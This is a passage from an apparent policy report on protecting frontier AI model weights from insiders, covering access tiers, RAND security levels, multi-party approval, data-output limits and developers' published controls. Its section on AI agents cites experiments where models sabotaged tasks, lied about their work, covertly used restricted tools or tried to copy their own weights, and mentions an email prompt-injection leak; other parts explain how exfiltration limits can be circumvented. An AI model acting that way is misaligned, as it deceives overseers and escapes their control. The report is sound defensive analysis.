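The closest published scheme grades access for outside organizations that test AI models for dangerous abilities. It is the "Access–Risk Matrix" in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security research institute. The project was supported by Google and drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. The matrix rates how much each of eight kinds of access contributes to risks such as theft of the model. "High" means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, "medium" that it meaningfully helps, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited.

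| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Manipulation of the model | Access that continues after it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Medium | Not applicable | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High |
| The computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall. But for theft, they rate reading the internals as riskier than changing them, which supports keeping the two abilities separate. They rate even prompting the model as a medium risk for theft, because someone who collects enough of its answers can use them to train an imitation.

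A developer couldn't turn these ratings directly into staff tiers. Seven of the eight kinds of access have at least one high rating, so sorting people by the highest rating their access has would put nearly everyone in the top tier. That would include an evaluator who can only send prompts, since prompting is a primary way to get around a model's safeguards. The ratings measure how much a kind of access helps an attacker, but tiers also need to account for how bad the result would be.

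The matrix also rates each kind of access separately, although the paper illustrates how an attacker might move from one to another. This separation may be why infrastructure gets only a medium rating for theft, while the example puts cloud technicians in Tier A. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and expect others to revise them. Their attention to access that remains when it is no longer needed would also apply well to staff.

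### Reporting the numbers to regulators

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose that developers report access numbers to regulators. Their guide covers the reports on internal AI use that they expect from developers under laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the report's section on insiders, a developer would explain its rules for access to its riskiest internal models. It would also give approximate numbers of employees and contractors who can prompt these models, train them further or reach their weights, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. It would separately report how many people can use versions with weaker safeguards. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the guide goes beyond the legal minimum.

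These numbers would clearly improve on what developers publish now. But the guide asks for them under role-based access rules, which describe granted access. The company in the example could report that 12 or 72 people have access to the weights, and the figure would be the same before and after it introduced the approval rule, even though the rule removed 175 people from the top tier. A regulator would learn more by asking how many people could copy the weights on their own and how the developer worked that out. The guide does ask for penetration tests of insider scenarios, in which hired testers try to get past the defenses, and these might expose some of the difference between granted access and what people can reach.

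Delaney and colleagues want the insider section to go to regulators as a confidential annex, because details of the defenses could help a malicious employee. That is a good reason to keep the routes secret but a much weaker one to withhold the totals, since knowing that 102 people could copy the weights would not tell any of them how to do it.

### AI systems that hold credentials

An AI agent with permission to change code on the servers has the same route to the weights as an engineer with that permission, so it needs its own point on the graph. A definition of insiders based on access covers the agent without rewording. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) found that most of the US government frameworks they examined cover only people, as CISA's definition does. The EU code, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, also covers models. It requires companies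 to protect against insider threats including sabotage by models and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out.

Sorting AI systems by skill would be especially unhelpful because every copy of a model has the same abilities. A copy that summarizes meetings differs from one that installs software on the servers mainly in what it can reach.

Agents can also extend the reach of the people who use them. Suppose the 400 researchers in Tier C can all instruct a coding agent that has its own permission to change server code. If nothing checks whether the person instructing it also has that permission, each researcher gains a route to the weights, and without the approval rule Tier A grows from 277 people to 677. Outsiders might also gain a route by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. Hurel and colleagues describe a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot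 in 2025, which let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant leak private data. A developer could close much of this gap by limiting an agent to the permissions of whoever is instructing it. Delaney and colleagues would also have developers report what level of privilege their models have when running commands, how much AI-written code goes into use without human review, and whether a model can expand its own access.

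Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, go further and call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff. They cite experiments in which models sabotaged tasks, lied about what they had done, covertly used restricted tools or tried to copy their own weights. They accept that behavior in such experiments doesn't necessarily carry over to ordinary use. The comparison seems right about what an agent's access would let it do, but less convincing about how likely the agent is to do it and how the company can respond.

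A company can't deter an AI agent with the threat of prison, but it can put the underlying model through thousands of staged opportunities to misbehave, which no employee would tolerate. A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave accordingly, which makes these tests less reliable. A company can also give an agent a credential that expires at the end of each task and record everything the agent does, with few of the objections that staff would raise.

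Headcounts don't work for AI agents either, because one model may run as thousands of copies, and adding them to the 277 would produce a meaningless total. It would be more useful to count the distinct roles in which agents hold credentials and note who can instruct the agent in each role.

The copies are also likely to share the same faults. Requiring a second approval protects a company because two employees are much less likely to both be dishonest than one is to be dishonest alone. If one copy writes a change and another approves it, whatever misled the first may well mislead the second. A developer that lets the same model do both jobs should therefore keep the agent in Tier A, along with everyone who can instruct it.

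## How would the RAND security levels change?

RAND does not appear to have revised its attacker categories to account for AI assistance. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the 2024 definitions unchanged, including the statement that OC3 insiders have much less expertise than the outside professionals in the same category. Part of the reason may be that they held their expert workshop more than a year earlier, in May 2025. However, Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, expects AI models to give increasing power to adversaries with few resources, as he writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

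The categories may not need revision for outside attackers, because they describe how capable an operation is. A hobbyist who performs like a professional thanks to AI belongs in OC2. SL2 still has to stop the same kind of operation, although more people can now mount one. But the scale has no higher category that fits an insider whose skills improve, because the next one up, OC4, describes operations on the scale of an intelligence agency.

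### What expert help changes

RAND's description of OC3 insiders as having "significantly less resources and expertise" is probably still right about resources but no longer about expertise. An employee acting alone still lacks a criminal gang's people, money and attack infrastructure, but a model can supply much of the expertise. The gang can use the same model, but it gains less because it already had that expertise.

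The case for one ordered scale is also weaker. RAND put the gang and the insider in the same category because stopping either takes comparable investment. That may still be true, since requiring two people to approve a transfer costs the same whether a novice or an expert asks for it. But some defenses work only because the insider doesn't know how to get around them, and a developer would have to replace those. RAND's judgment about cost dates from 2024, and the 2026 report repeats it without a new estimate.

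The exclusion of insiders from SL2 looks hardest to defend. A developer at SL2 promises to stop most attacks by a lone professional, but makes no promise about an employee who has similar skills, thanks to AI, and can already open the weights file. This gap mattered less when few employees had such skills. RAND orders its levels as it does because costs rise steeply from one to the next, and it generally advises developers to put mature versions of one level's controls in place before spending on the next. That advice is sensible for a security team planning its work, but it is a weaker reason for leaving insiders out of a label that regulators and the public may read as a measure of safety.

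### Moving insiders up a category

The simplest revision would keep the five categories and move insiders from OC3 to OC4, on the grounds that AI has made them more dangerous. Policies that cite the levels could stay as they are, and RAND would have to rewrite only two definitions.

This would delay protection against insiders, because a developer could reach SL3 without defending against its own staff. The category number reflects how capable an attacker is, but it also determines how early a developer has to defend against that attacker. This ordering works for outsiders because the most capable operations are rare and expensive to stop, so a developer can reasonably leave them until later. But an employee with access to the weights is present from the day the company has weights to steal.

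RAND could instead divide insiders by skill, leaving ordinary employees in OC3 and moving those with expert help to OC4. But if nearly everyone can get expert help, nearly every insider would end up in OC4, and SL3 would again cover almost none of them.

Moving insiders down to OC2 would introduce protection against them earlier, at SL2, but would make that level much more expensive because developers would need SL3's insider measures to reach it. Each category also includes, by definition, the capacities of those below it, so the gang in OC3 would need to start with an insider's access, which contradicts its own definition. RAND could drop the rule that each category includes those below it, but then the categories would no longer form a single scale.

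### Splitting the scale into a grid

A grid would rate attackers on capacity along one side and access along the other. Capacity covers people, time, money, infrastructure and expertise. Access would use tiers like those in the earlier example, where Tier A contains everyone who could copy the weights without help. The version below includes only the highest and lowest levels of access and shows the category RAND would assign to each attacker.

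| Capacity apart from access | No access | Tier A access |
|---|---|---|
| One novice | Novice outsider: OC1 | Novice who can copy the weights: OC3 |
| Ten professionals | Criminal group: OC3 | Criminal group that has bribed an engineer: OC3 |
| A state service | State service working from outside: OC4 or OC5 | State service with a recruited insider: OC4 or OC5 |

The novice outsider is the weakest attacker in the grid. AI may help a novice perform like a competent professional, but SL2 is already meant to stop most such professionals.

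A novice who can copy the weights doesn't need to break in, so the developer's outer defenses don't stop them. The only obstacles are internal controls, such as a limit on what leaves the network or a rule that a colleague must approve the transfer. AI probably helps this kind of insider the most, because they already have the access and lack only the knowledge to use it.

The criminal group has plenty of knowledge but no access, so it must first find a software flaw or take over someone's account. Hardware security keys and up-to-date software make that harder, though they would not stop the novice who already has access.

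A state intelligence service with a recruited insider has both access and expertise. It can tell the recruit exactly which file to copy and supply the equipment and software to get the file out of the building. AI adds relatively little expertise because the service already employs experts, although AI might make their work cheaper.

Three of the six cells contain OC3, even though a gang that has bribed an engineer is clearly more dangerous than the same gang without one or the novice acting alone. RAND's scores show that an OC3 operation has a good chance of bribing someone, so a developer at SL3 should be prepared for it. But the category doesn't show whether the bribe has already worked.

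### Where the single ordering breaks

The novice outsider has the lowest capacity and access in the grid, and the state service with a recruit has the highest, so they rank last and first. The novice with access and the criminal group can't be ranked against each other, because the novice has more access and the group has more capacity. An ordering like this, in which some pairs have no ranking, is called a partial order.

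RAND ranks this pair equally, but which of them is more dangerous depends on the company they attack. Suppose Company X has excellent outer defenses and lets its researchers copy the weights freely. Company Y has ordinary outer defenses but requires a second person to approve any copying. The chances of a successful theft below are invented.

| Company | Criminal group with no access | Novice with weight access and AI help |
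|---|---|---|
| X: strong outside, open inside | 5% | 70% |
| Y: ordinary outside, second approval inside | 40% | 15% |

At Company Y, the gang might use an unknown software flaw to take over two employees' laptops, then approve its own request. The novice would have to deceive a colleague or break into the colleague's account, and would be an obvious suspect afterward. No single ranking of the two attackers can be right for both companies, because the gang is the greater danger at Y and the novice is by far the greater danger at X.

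RAND avoids an error at SL3 by requiring the measures against both kinds of attacker, so neither company would qualify. Both might be rated SL2, even though Company X could truthfully report that it can withstand criminal gangs, and Company Y that it can withstand most employees acting alone. A grid would show this large difference, which the single rating hides.

### What a grid would cost

A full grid would be a lot of work to fill in. RAND scored 38 attack methods for five categories, which makes 190 scores. A grid with five capacity levels and five kinds of access (none, plus the four tiers) would have 25 cells and need 950 scores. Most of RAND's experts commented on fewer than half of the methods even in the smaller exercise, so many of the new scores would be based on very few opinions.

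AI assistance makes the grid somewhat simpler. If every insider has expert help, a novice and an expert with the same access belong in the same row. Insiders would still need separate rows according to who supports them, because a criminal group or a state can provide money, equipment and a buyer. RAND could therefore use five rows for outsiders and three for insiders: those acting alone, those supported by a criminal group and those supported by a state.

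Outsiders can also steal an employee's access, so the two sides of the grid aren't independent. A developer that wants to stop a criminal group should at least plan for ten professionals with an ordinary employee's account. Its access controls therefore need to defend against outsiders as well as staff.

Regulators would probably find 25 cells unusable, so a developer could summarize its position in two statements. The first would name the strongest outside operation it can withstand. The second would name the most access a person could have without being able to steal the weights alone. RAND has already accepted a similar complication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave research ideas their own five security levels, and they suggest that a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. A developer can report separate levels for insiders and outsiders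 in the same way.

### Leaving the scale alone

RAND could also reasonably leave the levels unchanged. It already tells developers at SL3 to assume that attackers have "unexpected access or capabilities", whether because they are insiders, know of unreported software flaws, or have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. An employee who uses a powerful AI model in an attack fits that description, so a developer that has followed this advice has already planned for the problem.

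RAND also defines its levels by results. A system is at SL3 if it can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders, so SL3 becomes harder to reach as insiders become more capable, even if the definition stays the same. The list of recommended measures does need regular review, because a developer could complete the 2024 list and still fail to stop an insider in 2026. RAND wrote that the lists would likely need corrections over time.

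This answer is nearly sufficient for developers at SL3 or above, but it doesn't help at SL2, where developers aren't told to assume unexpected access. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of insider. No defense can work if a developer assumes that an attacker might have any level of access, so the developer has to decide how much access to plan for. RAND's single phrase, "significant access", gives little help with that decision.

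The grid is therefore most useful to people who write or read security promises, and to developers that have not reached SL3. A developer with mature SL3 defenses could keep RAND's scale and update its measures.

### Controls that would start earlier

RAND has not proposed the changes in this part. They follow from applying its own method to an insider with expert help.

Under RAND's rule, a defense starts at the lowest security level whose attackers have a realistic chance of using the method it guards against. Apart from access, a novice who can copy the weights is only as capable as an OC1 attacker. If access no longer put this person in OC3, the rule would require defenses against such copying from SL1 onward. In practice, the need for these defenses depends on whether the developer has weights worth protecting and at least one person who can reach them. A developer that plans to publish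 its weights would not need these defenses to keep them secret.

| Control | Where RAND introduces it | Where it would start |
|---|---|---|
| Software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy | SL3 | As soon as anyone can reach the weights |
| Multi-party authorization for sensitive actions | SL3 | As soon as anyone can reach the weights, for copying them or changing who can |
| Continuing review of who uses the weights and how | SL3 (lower levels require only that developers keep logs) | As soon as anyone can reach the weights |
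| Insider threat program | SL3 | A basic version as soon as anyone can reach the weights, the full version at SL3 |
| Insider tests by an elite outside team | SL3 | SL3, with simpler tests earlier |
| Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | SL4 | SL4 |
| Integrity testing of employees | SL4 | SL4 |

Restricted interfaces and multi-party authorization should come first because they limit what one person can do, regardless of skill. In the earlier example, an approval rule cut the number of people who could single-handedly copy the weights from 277 to 102. A developer could meet every SL2 requirement and still leave all 277 able to do so.

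Log review should start early because a log that nobody reads can't stop a theft, though it can help investigators afterward. SL2 requires developers to log sensitive interactions with the weights, but RAND adds continuing manual review and automatic detection of unusual activity only at SL3. A small developer could begin by alerting a second person whenever someone copies the weights.

A full insider threat program needs specialists, but a basic one could consist of a person responsible for the problem, a way for staff to report concerns, and a procedure for removing access when someone leaves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide some precedent for starting this early. For research ideas, they include exit procedures, security training and whistleblower protection at level 2, under a heading about insider threats, even though OC2 contains no insiders. At the same level, they recommend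 sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. They leave the full program until level 3 and two-person access until level 4, which is later than RAND introduces multi-party authorization for weights. The later timing is understandable because researchers need to discuss ideas every day but rarely need to copy a weights file.

Hardware limits can stay at SL4. An insider can't turn them off by changing software, but a developer can get part of that benefit before SL4 by requiring a second person to approve software changes. RAND introduces hardware limits at the point where it no longer trusts software alone to protect the most critical parts of a system, and ordinary employees' access to expert help doesn't clearly change that judgment.

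Integrity testing can probably stay there too. Police forces do this by staging an opportunity for misconduct and watching what an officer does. An AI developer might have someone pose as a recruiter and approach its engineers. This would be most useful against foreign intelligence services, which first appear in OC4. It provides little information about an employee who develops a grievance six months after passing, and it could damage trust at a small company. A developer that has made it hard for any one person to steal the weights also has less need to know who is honest.

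The main objection to moving controls to lower security levels is that they might distract developers from basic security. RAND reports that its experts overwhelmingly agreed on the importance of sound foundations, and an approval rule offers little protection if an attacker can take over the server that enforces it. It would therefore be better to leave SL2 as it is and add a separate set of insider controls, which a developer would adopt once someone can access the weights. A developer could then see whether it had completed each set.

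### How the SL5 Standard treats insiders

The SL5 Task Force has already put something close to the grid into a draft standard. The task force is a nonprofit, founded in March 2025, that wants leading AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the standard's first version, a preliminary draft, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement.

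The draft keeps RAND's top category, OC5, for outside adversaries. For staff, it uses a separate scale of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. A developer assigns each position a level based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure, a criterion that doesn't mention technical skill. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the weights. This scale fills in the bottom row of the grid and divides it by access.

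The developer asks more of staff in higher-level positions. Everyone completes a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs, and those at SenL-4 must also give notice of travel. Investigators interview SenL-4 and SenL-5 staff and their references. The time between rescreenings only falls from 18 months at the lowest level to 13 at the highest, but monitoring between checks becomes much more intensive.

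In addition to vetting, Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorize operations on the weights, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. Two authorized people must be in the most protected areas at all times. Everyone except SenL-5 staff needs a SenL-5 escort there, including SenL-4 staff and vendors. The escort rule clearly covers a visiting hardware technician, whose status Anthropic's 2025 footnote left unclear.

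The systems that hold the weights also have a physical limit on how much data can leave, which should slow a thief regardless of skill or job title. Staff may not write and run code interactively on these systems, and all code must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs there. A dishonest engineer would therefore find an AI model's code much less useful, because the engineer couldn't run it until it passed testing and was signed.

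The draft has two important gaps. The first is in vetting and monitoring staff. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is sufficient against the most capable states and say that developers may need help from government. They also leave open whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow developers to monitor staff as intended. The second is that they describe misaligned or compromised AI models as a distinct form of insider threat but leave measures specific to them for later versions. This omission is awkward because the standard is intended mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research.

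The draft also covers only SL5, so it doesn't show how a developer at SL2 should treat its insiders. It is still good evidence that security specialists find it practical to rate outsiders by capacity and staff by access.

### What happens to policies that cite the levels

Until April 2026, Google's safety policy recommended RAND's SL2, which does not cover insiders, for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, replaces this with "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals to SL2. These measures include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and tests that simulate capable attackers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the AI governance group GovAI, welcomes the higher standard, especially its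 attention to insiders.

Google has in effect added insider controls to SL2 without waiting for RAND to revise it. But the two examples that deal directly with staff, insider risk teams and background checks, don't limit what one person with access can do alone. Google mentions measures to prevent "unilateral access" only at its Security Level 3, which it recommends for models that have substantially accelerated AI development. The derivation above suggests that these measures should come before background checks, since a background check doesn't stop someone who passes it and later decides to steal the weights. Google does name hardened interfaces to unreleased weights as an example of the protection that dangerous models need, and its actual security may exceed its recommendations.

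Google's reasoning about weapons also depends on RAND's combined category. Google recommends Security Level 2+ for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, partly because those who would benefit most have low to medium resources. It argues that such people are unlikely to threaten the weights "at the level of OC3 groups". This is plausible for outsiders, but an employee with access to the weights may have few resources and still belong to OC3. Someone else could also use weights the employee leaked. If RAND rated capacity and access separately, Google would have to make its argument for outsiders and insiders separately.

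At present, "SL3" means that a system can likely withstand both criminal syndicates and insiders. If RAND adopted a grid that separated the two, SL3 might describe only the outside operations a system can withstand, and a policy that cited it would need a second statement about staff. For example, Google could promise to withstand an OC3 operation from outside and any one employee acting alone with the best AI model available to them. This would be longer than "Security Level 3", but outsiders could test it more easily.

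A revision by RAND also wouldn't automatically change Google's policy. Google cites particular pages of the 2024 report and adopts its goals and principles, not its lists of measures. If RAND moved multi-party authorization from SL3 to SL2, Google wouldn't have to do the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticized an earlier version of the policy for vaguely promising security "generally aligned" with RAND's levels, and version 3.1 keeps that phrase. Google can also accept a lower level than it recommends if, for example, its security matches what other developers apply to similar models.

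For some time after a revision, "SL3" would therefore mean different things in older and newer policies. RAND could avoid much of this confusion by keeping the existing numbers and definitions and adding a letter for insiders. A developer that met SL2 and could also stop anyone in Tier A, acting alone, from stealing the weights might call itself "SL2-A". Policies that cite plain SL2 would keep their current meaning, and readers would know that those policies include no promise about insiders.

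## What would minimizing access require, and what would it cost?

A developer that promised to stop any one employee from stealing its weights would have to take access away from people as well as sort them into tiers by access. Access minimization means reducing how many people can reach an asset, how long they can reach it, and what they can do with it. The early steps mostly take staff time. The later ones need special hardware, some of which nobody appears to have built yet.

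### Fewer people, for less time

The obvious first step is to remove permissions that nobody needs. A security team can list everyone who can reach the weights, ask what each person uses them for, and withdraw access from anyone without a good reason to keep it. This works equally well against novices and experts, because an AI model's advice is no use to someone with no route to the weights. The team also has to remove indirect routes, such as the right to change code on the servers.

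At SL3, RAND sets a separate cap on the number of people with each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights in an environment that limits output, up to 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. No third-party service may have access.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these numbers. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company aggressively cuts the number of authorized people, for example to the low tens, because each additional person is someone a recruiter could bribe or threaten and whose account a hacker could take over. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The main objection is lost productivity, since many researchers and engineers work with the weights and would have to wait for the few who kept access. RAND thinks restricted interfaces can ease much of this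 conflict. The two sides may also partly have meant different things by access, since RAND's own caps allow 20 people to make copies, which is close to the low tens, but 100 people to run code, which is well above it.

The people who keep access rarely need it all the time. SL3 rules out standing access, so staff have to renew their permissions periodically. Under a stricter version, staff get permission for one task and lose it after a few hours. Suppose 60 engineers have standing access to the weights, which amounts to 10,080 person-hours a week (60 times 168). If each engineer needs only two four-hour sessions a week and has access only during them, the total falls to 480, a reduction of about 95 percent, and about three people have access at any moment on average. A hacker who steals one engineer's password usually won't be able to reach the weights with it.

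Time limits are weaker against an employee who plans a theft, who can request a session and steal the weights during it. The employee still has to give a reason and act within a recorded period, which may deter them. Technical skill doesn't extend the session unless the employee can also tamper with the system that grants it.

### Using weights without copying them

SL3 bars even authorized users from reading the weights directly, and RAND describes several ways for them to work without doing so.

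The most restrictive option is a small set of functions that the security team has checked. For ordinary use, a function accepts text and returns the model's reply. Training is harder to support because a researcher has to run examples through the model, measure its errors, and send error signals (gradients) back through it to work out how to adjust it. RAND suggests one function that accepts an input in numerical form and returns the output of the model's final layer, and another that accepts gradients for the final layer and returns the matching gradients for the input. The weights stay on the server throughout.

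Functions like these can leak the model's weights. Even one that returns a single weight could let a short program collect the whole model by calling it billions of times. RAND also warns against letting researchers choose any formula for measuring the model's error, because an engineer could easily use the results to extract the weights. Skill matters again here, and an AI model might help a novice find a trick the security team missed. The best protection is to keep the functions few and simple and to use as little outside code as possible.

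Researchers who need more freedom could run any code on a server that limits its total output. In one of RAND's examples, the server releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour, so extracting two terabytes of weights would take about 570 years. In another, each approved researcher gets a monthly quota of one gigabyte, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need about 167 years to extract two terabytes, but all 50 accounts could release 600 gigabytes a year and finish in 40 months. RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the weights' size per year, and 50 full quotas would exceed that limit for any model smaller than 60 terabytes. A developer would therefore need to cap total output as well as each researcher's.

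The most flexible option is an isolated room where engineers can do whatever they want with the weights, on computers with no network connection or working USB ports. Guards or scanners stop anyone from carrying storage devices in or out. This relies on people being unable to memorize or write down much of a multi-terabyte file. RAND considers it promising for the most demanding work, but expensive and hard to scale.

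Companies still have to copy the full weights occasionally, for example to open a new data center. RAND would have several people approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

### A second person's approval

Multi-party authorization, which shrank the top tier in the earlier staff example, limits even the most skilled insider. It has to cover changes to sensitive code as well as copying, and RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass it with a "force submit" button, direct file access or a software flaw. SL4 also requires a wait of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the software that handles the weights, so that a hacker who controls several laptops overnight can't propose and approve one before anyone notices.

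Requiring a second approval also makes the number of authorized people less important. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal the weights, independently of the others. (The figure is invented.)

| People with access | Chance that at least one would steal | Chance that at least two would steal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |

On these assumptions, 100 people who need each other's approval are less dangerous than 20 who can act alone. The calculation somewhat overstates the rule's benefit, because a thief might deceive an honest approver, and a foreign service might recruit two colleagues together. It still suggests that a developer unable to reduce the number of people with access to the low tens should focus on ensuring that nobody can act alone.

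### How long two terabytes take to leave

A developer can take advantage of the weights' size by slowing all data that leaves the machines that hold them. Even an expert can't send data faster than the link's hardware allows. Two terabytes (16 trillion bits) would take about 4.4 hours to transfer at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about 185 days at one megabit (a million bits) per second.

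But an insider can reduce the amount of data. Developers often store each weight with 16 bits, but models work fairly well with four, which cuts a two-terabyte file to 500 gigabytes. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. The safety margin has to be large because AI could help an insider with compression.

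| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 5% of the full file per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 20 years |
| Four-bit copy | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit copy | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 12 days | 15 months |

The last column uses RAND's suggested limit for SL4, which is about 25 kilobits per second for this model. A one-megabit link is about 40 times faster.

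The limit must apply to every path out. If a company restricts nine links to one megabit per second but forgets a tenth that runs at a gigabit, a thief needs 4.4 hours, the same as if there were no limit. Even ten restricted links could together carry the full weights out in 18.5 days, so RAND applies its SL4 limit to the total across all connections. It also wants the limit built into hardware, for example with cables that can carry only a little data. Someone could also carry the weights out on a two-terabyte drive, which is why SL4 bans phones and USB sticks near the machines.

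Data limits and time limits reinforce each other. In a four-hour session at one gigabit per second, an engineer could take 1.8 terabytes, nearly the whole file. At one megabit per second, the same session yields 1.8 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of it.

RAND describes a "heated debate" among its experts over output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and barely disruptive to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to apply without severely harming that work. For a research server, the supporters seem to be right, because researchers can analyze large results on the server and take out only charts and short summaries.

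The skeptics' case is stronger for servers that answer customers. Suppose a data center produces a million tokens (pieces of words) per second, at about four bytes each. The replies would amount to two terabytes in less than six days, so a limit on outgoing data loose enough for customers would also let a thief take the weights in a week by disguising them as replies. RAND's answer at SL4 is to pass all traffic through simple, specialized hardware that supports little more than asking the model for a reply. That would make the weights much harder to disguise, but a developer would have to rebuild part of its data center.

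A limit also only delays a theft. If nobody looks at the traffic for 185 days, the thief finishes anyway.

### Hardware that shuts out operators

Someone has to install, repair and manage the machines, and administrators can normally read whatever is in a computer's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent them from reading the model weights there. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected area inside a processor, and the processor blocks even administrators from reading that area.

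RAND sets demanding conditions for using confidential computing to protect model weights. The processor must generate the encryption key inside the protected area and never release it. It must run only code that reviewers have audited and signed, and that code must output only the model's replies. The hardware must also resist someone who opens the machine and attacks the chips, which AI processors with confidential computing did not do in 2024. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technique was a strategic next step, although it was not ready for full commercial use.

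For SL5, RAND proposed a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, similar to the devices that protect the internet's most sensitive encryption keys. The module could run a model and fine-tune it in limited ways, but it would have no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no existing version. Two years later, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from government, industry and research what AI security most needed. Confidential computing for weights and other key components ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth.

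Cloud companies already sell something less ambitious. Amazon says that its Nitro System, the chips and software that run its cloud servers, gives its staff no way to log in to a customer's server or read its memory. If that is true, it is much better than a rule against looking, because a technician with an AI model's help can break a rule but can't use a login that doesn't exist. Amazon also has a strong commercial reason to keep the promise, since many other customers rely on it.

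However, Amazon designs the chips and writes the software, so its customers have to trust that nobody there will issue an update that adds a way in. The lack of a login also doesn't stop someone from taking a machine apart, so Nitro protects well against a curious technician but much less well against the corporate espionage team that Habryka imagined. RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't provide the isolation SL4 requires, although a more specialized service might.

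A developer could therefore reasonably take ordinary cloud technicians out of its top tier, but it should keep in that tier anyone who can change the underlying software or dismantle the machines. Shutting out the cloud company's staff also does not limit the access of the developer's own administrators, who can still reach the weights through the developer's account.

### What developers say they have done

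Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a working version of the temporary, approved access to weights that the company planned in 2024. Employees must also use a physical security key, and each permission expires automatically. The company requires extra reviews for some changes to code that handles weights or security. These rules apply even to the people with access whom Anthropic excluded from the scope of its security standard in the month the report was published.

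Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary". It expected eventually to set them low enough that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still have great difficulty taking the weights before anyone noticed. To work out the limits, it had to learn how data left its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks. It thought it might one day have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

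The report leaves out the figures an outsider would need to judge these controls, such as how many people may request access, how long a permission lasts and how fast data can leave. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks, so some people could presumably still get around some of the rules. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, a shorter Anthropic announcement, says the controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for states.

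Anthropic's 2026 risk reports add some evidence about how well its controls work. A February report includes an appendix on weight security that gives an overview of the company's notable controls. The August report is less reassuring about monitoring. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that offline monitoring, which examines past activity, still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. An insider in one of those gaps might go unnoticed long enough to defeat a data limit.

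The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident from the same report. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to models. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

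Nobody took any weights. The incident is consistent with the case for restricted interfaces, because the people who improperly gained use of a model did not gain the ability to copy it. But an interface that fully protects the weights can still let someone use a dangerous model. In practice, the contractors could access far more than they had been granted, and Anthropic did not discover this by itself.

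Other companies have described mostly physical measures. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces" and has different access rules for private and public meeting rooms. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. Such barriers make it harder to plant a recorder in a conference room, but they do little to limit an engineer who has permission to change server code and is working from home.

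### Knowledge can't be locked on a server

Data limits can't protect an idea that fits in a sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the ideas they want to protect "algorithmic insights", which can be extremely valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved about every eight months the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. Participants in RAND's workshop observed that an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind modern language models could have leaked through a conversation at a party.

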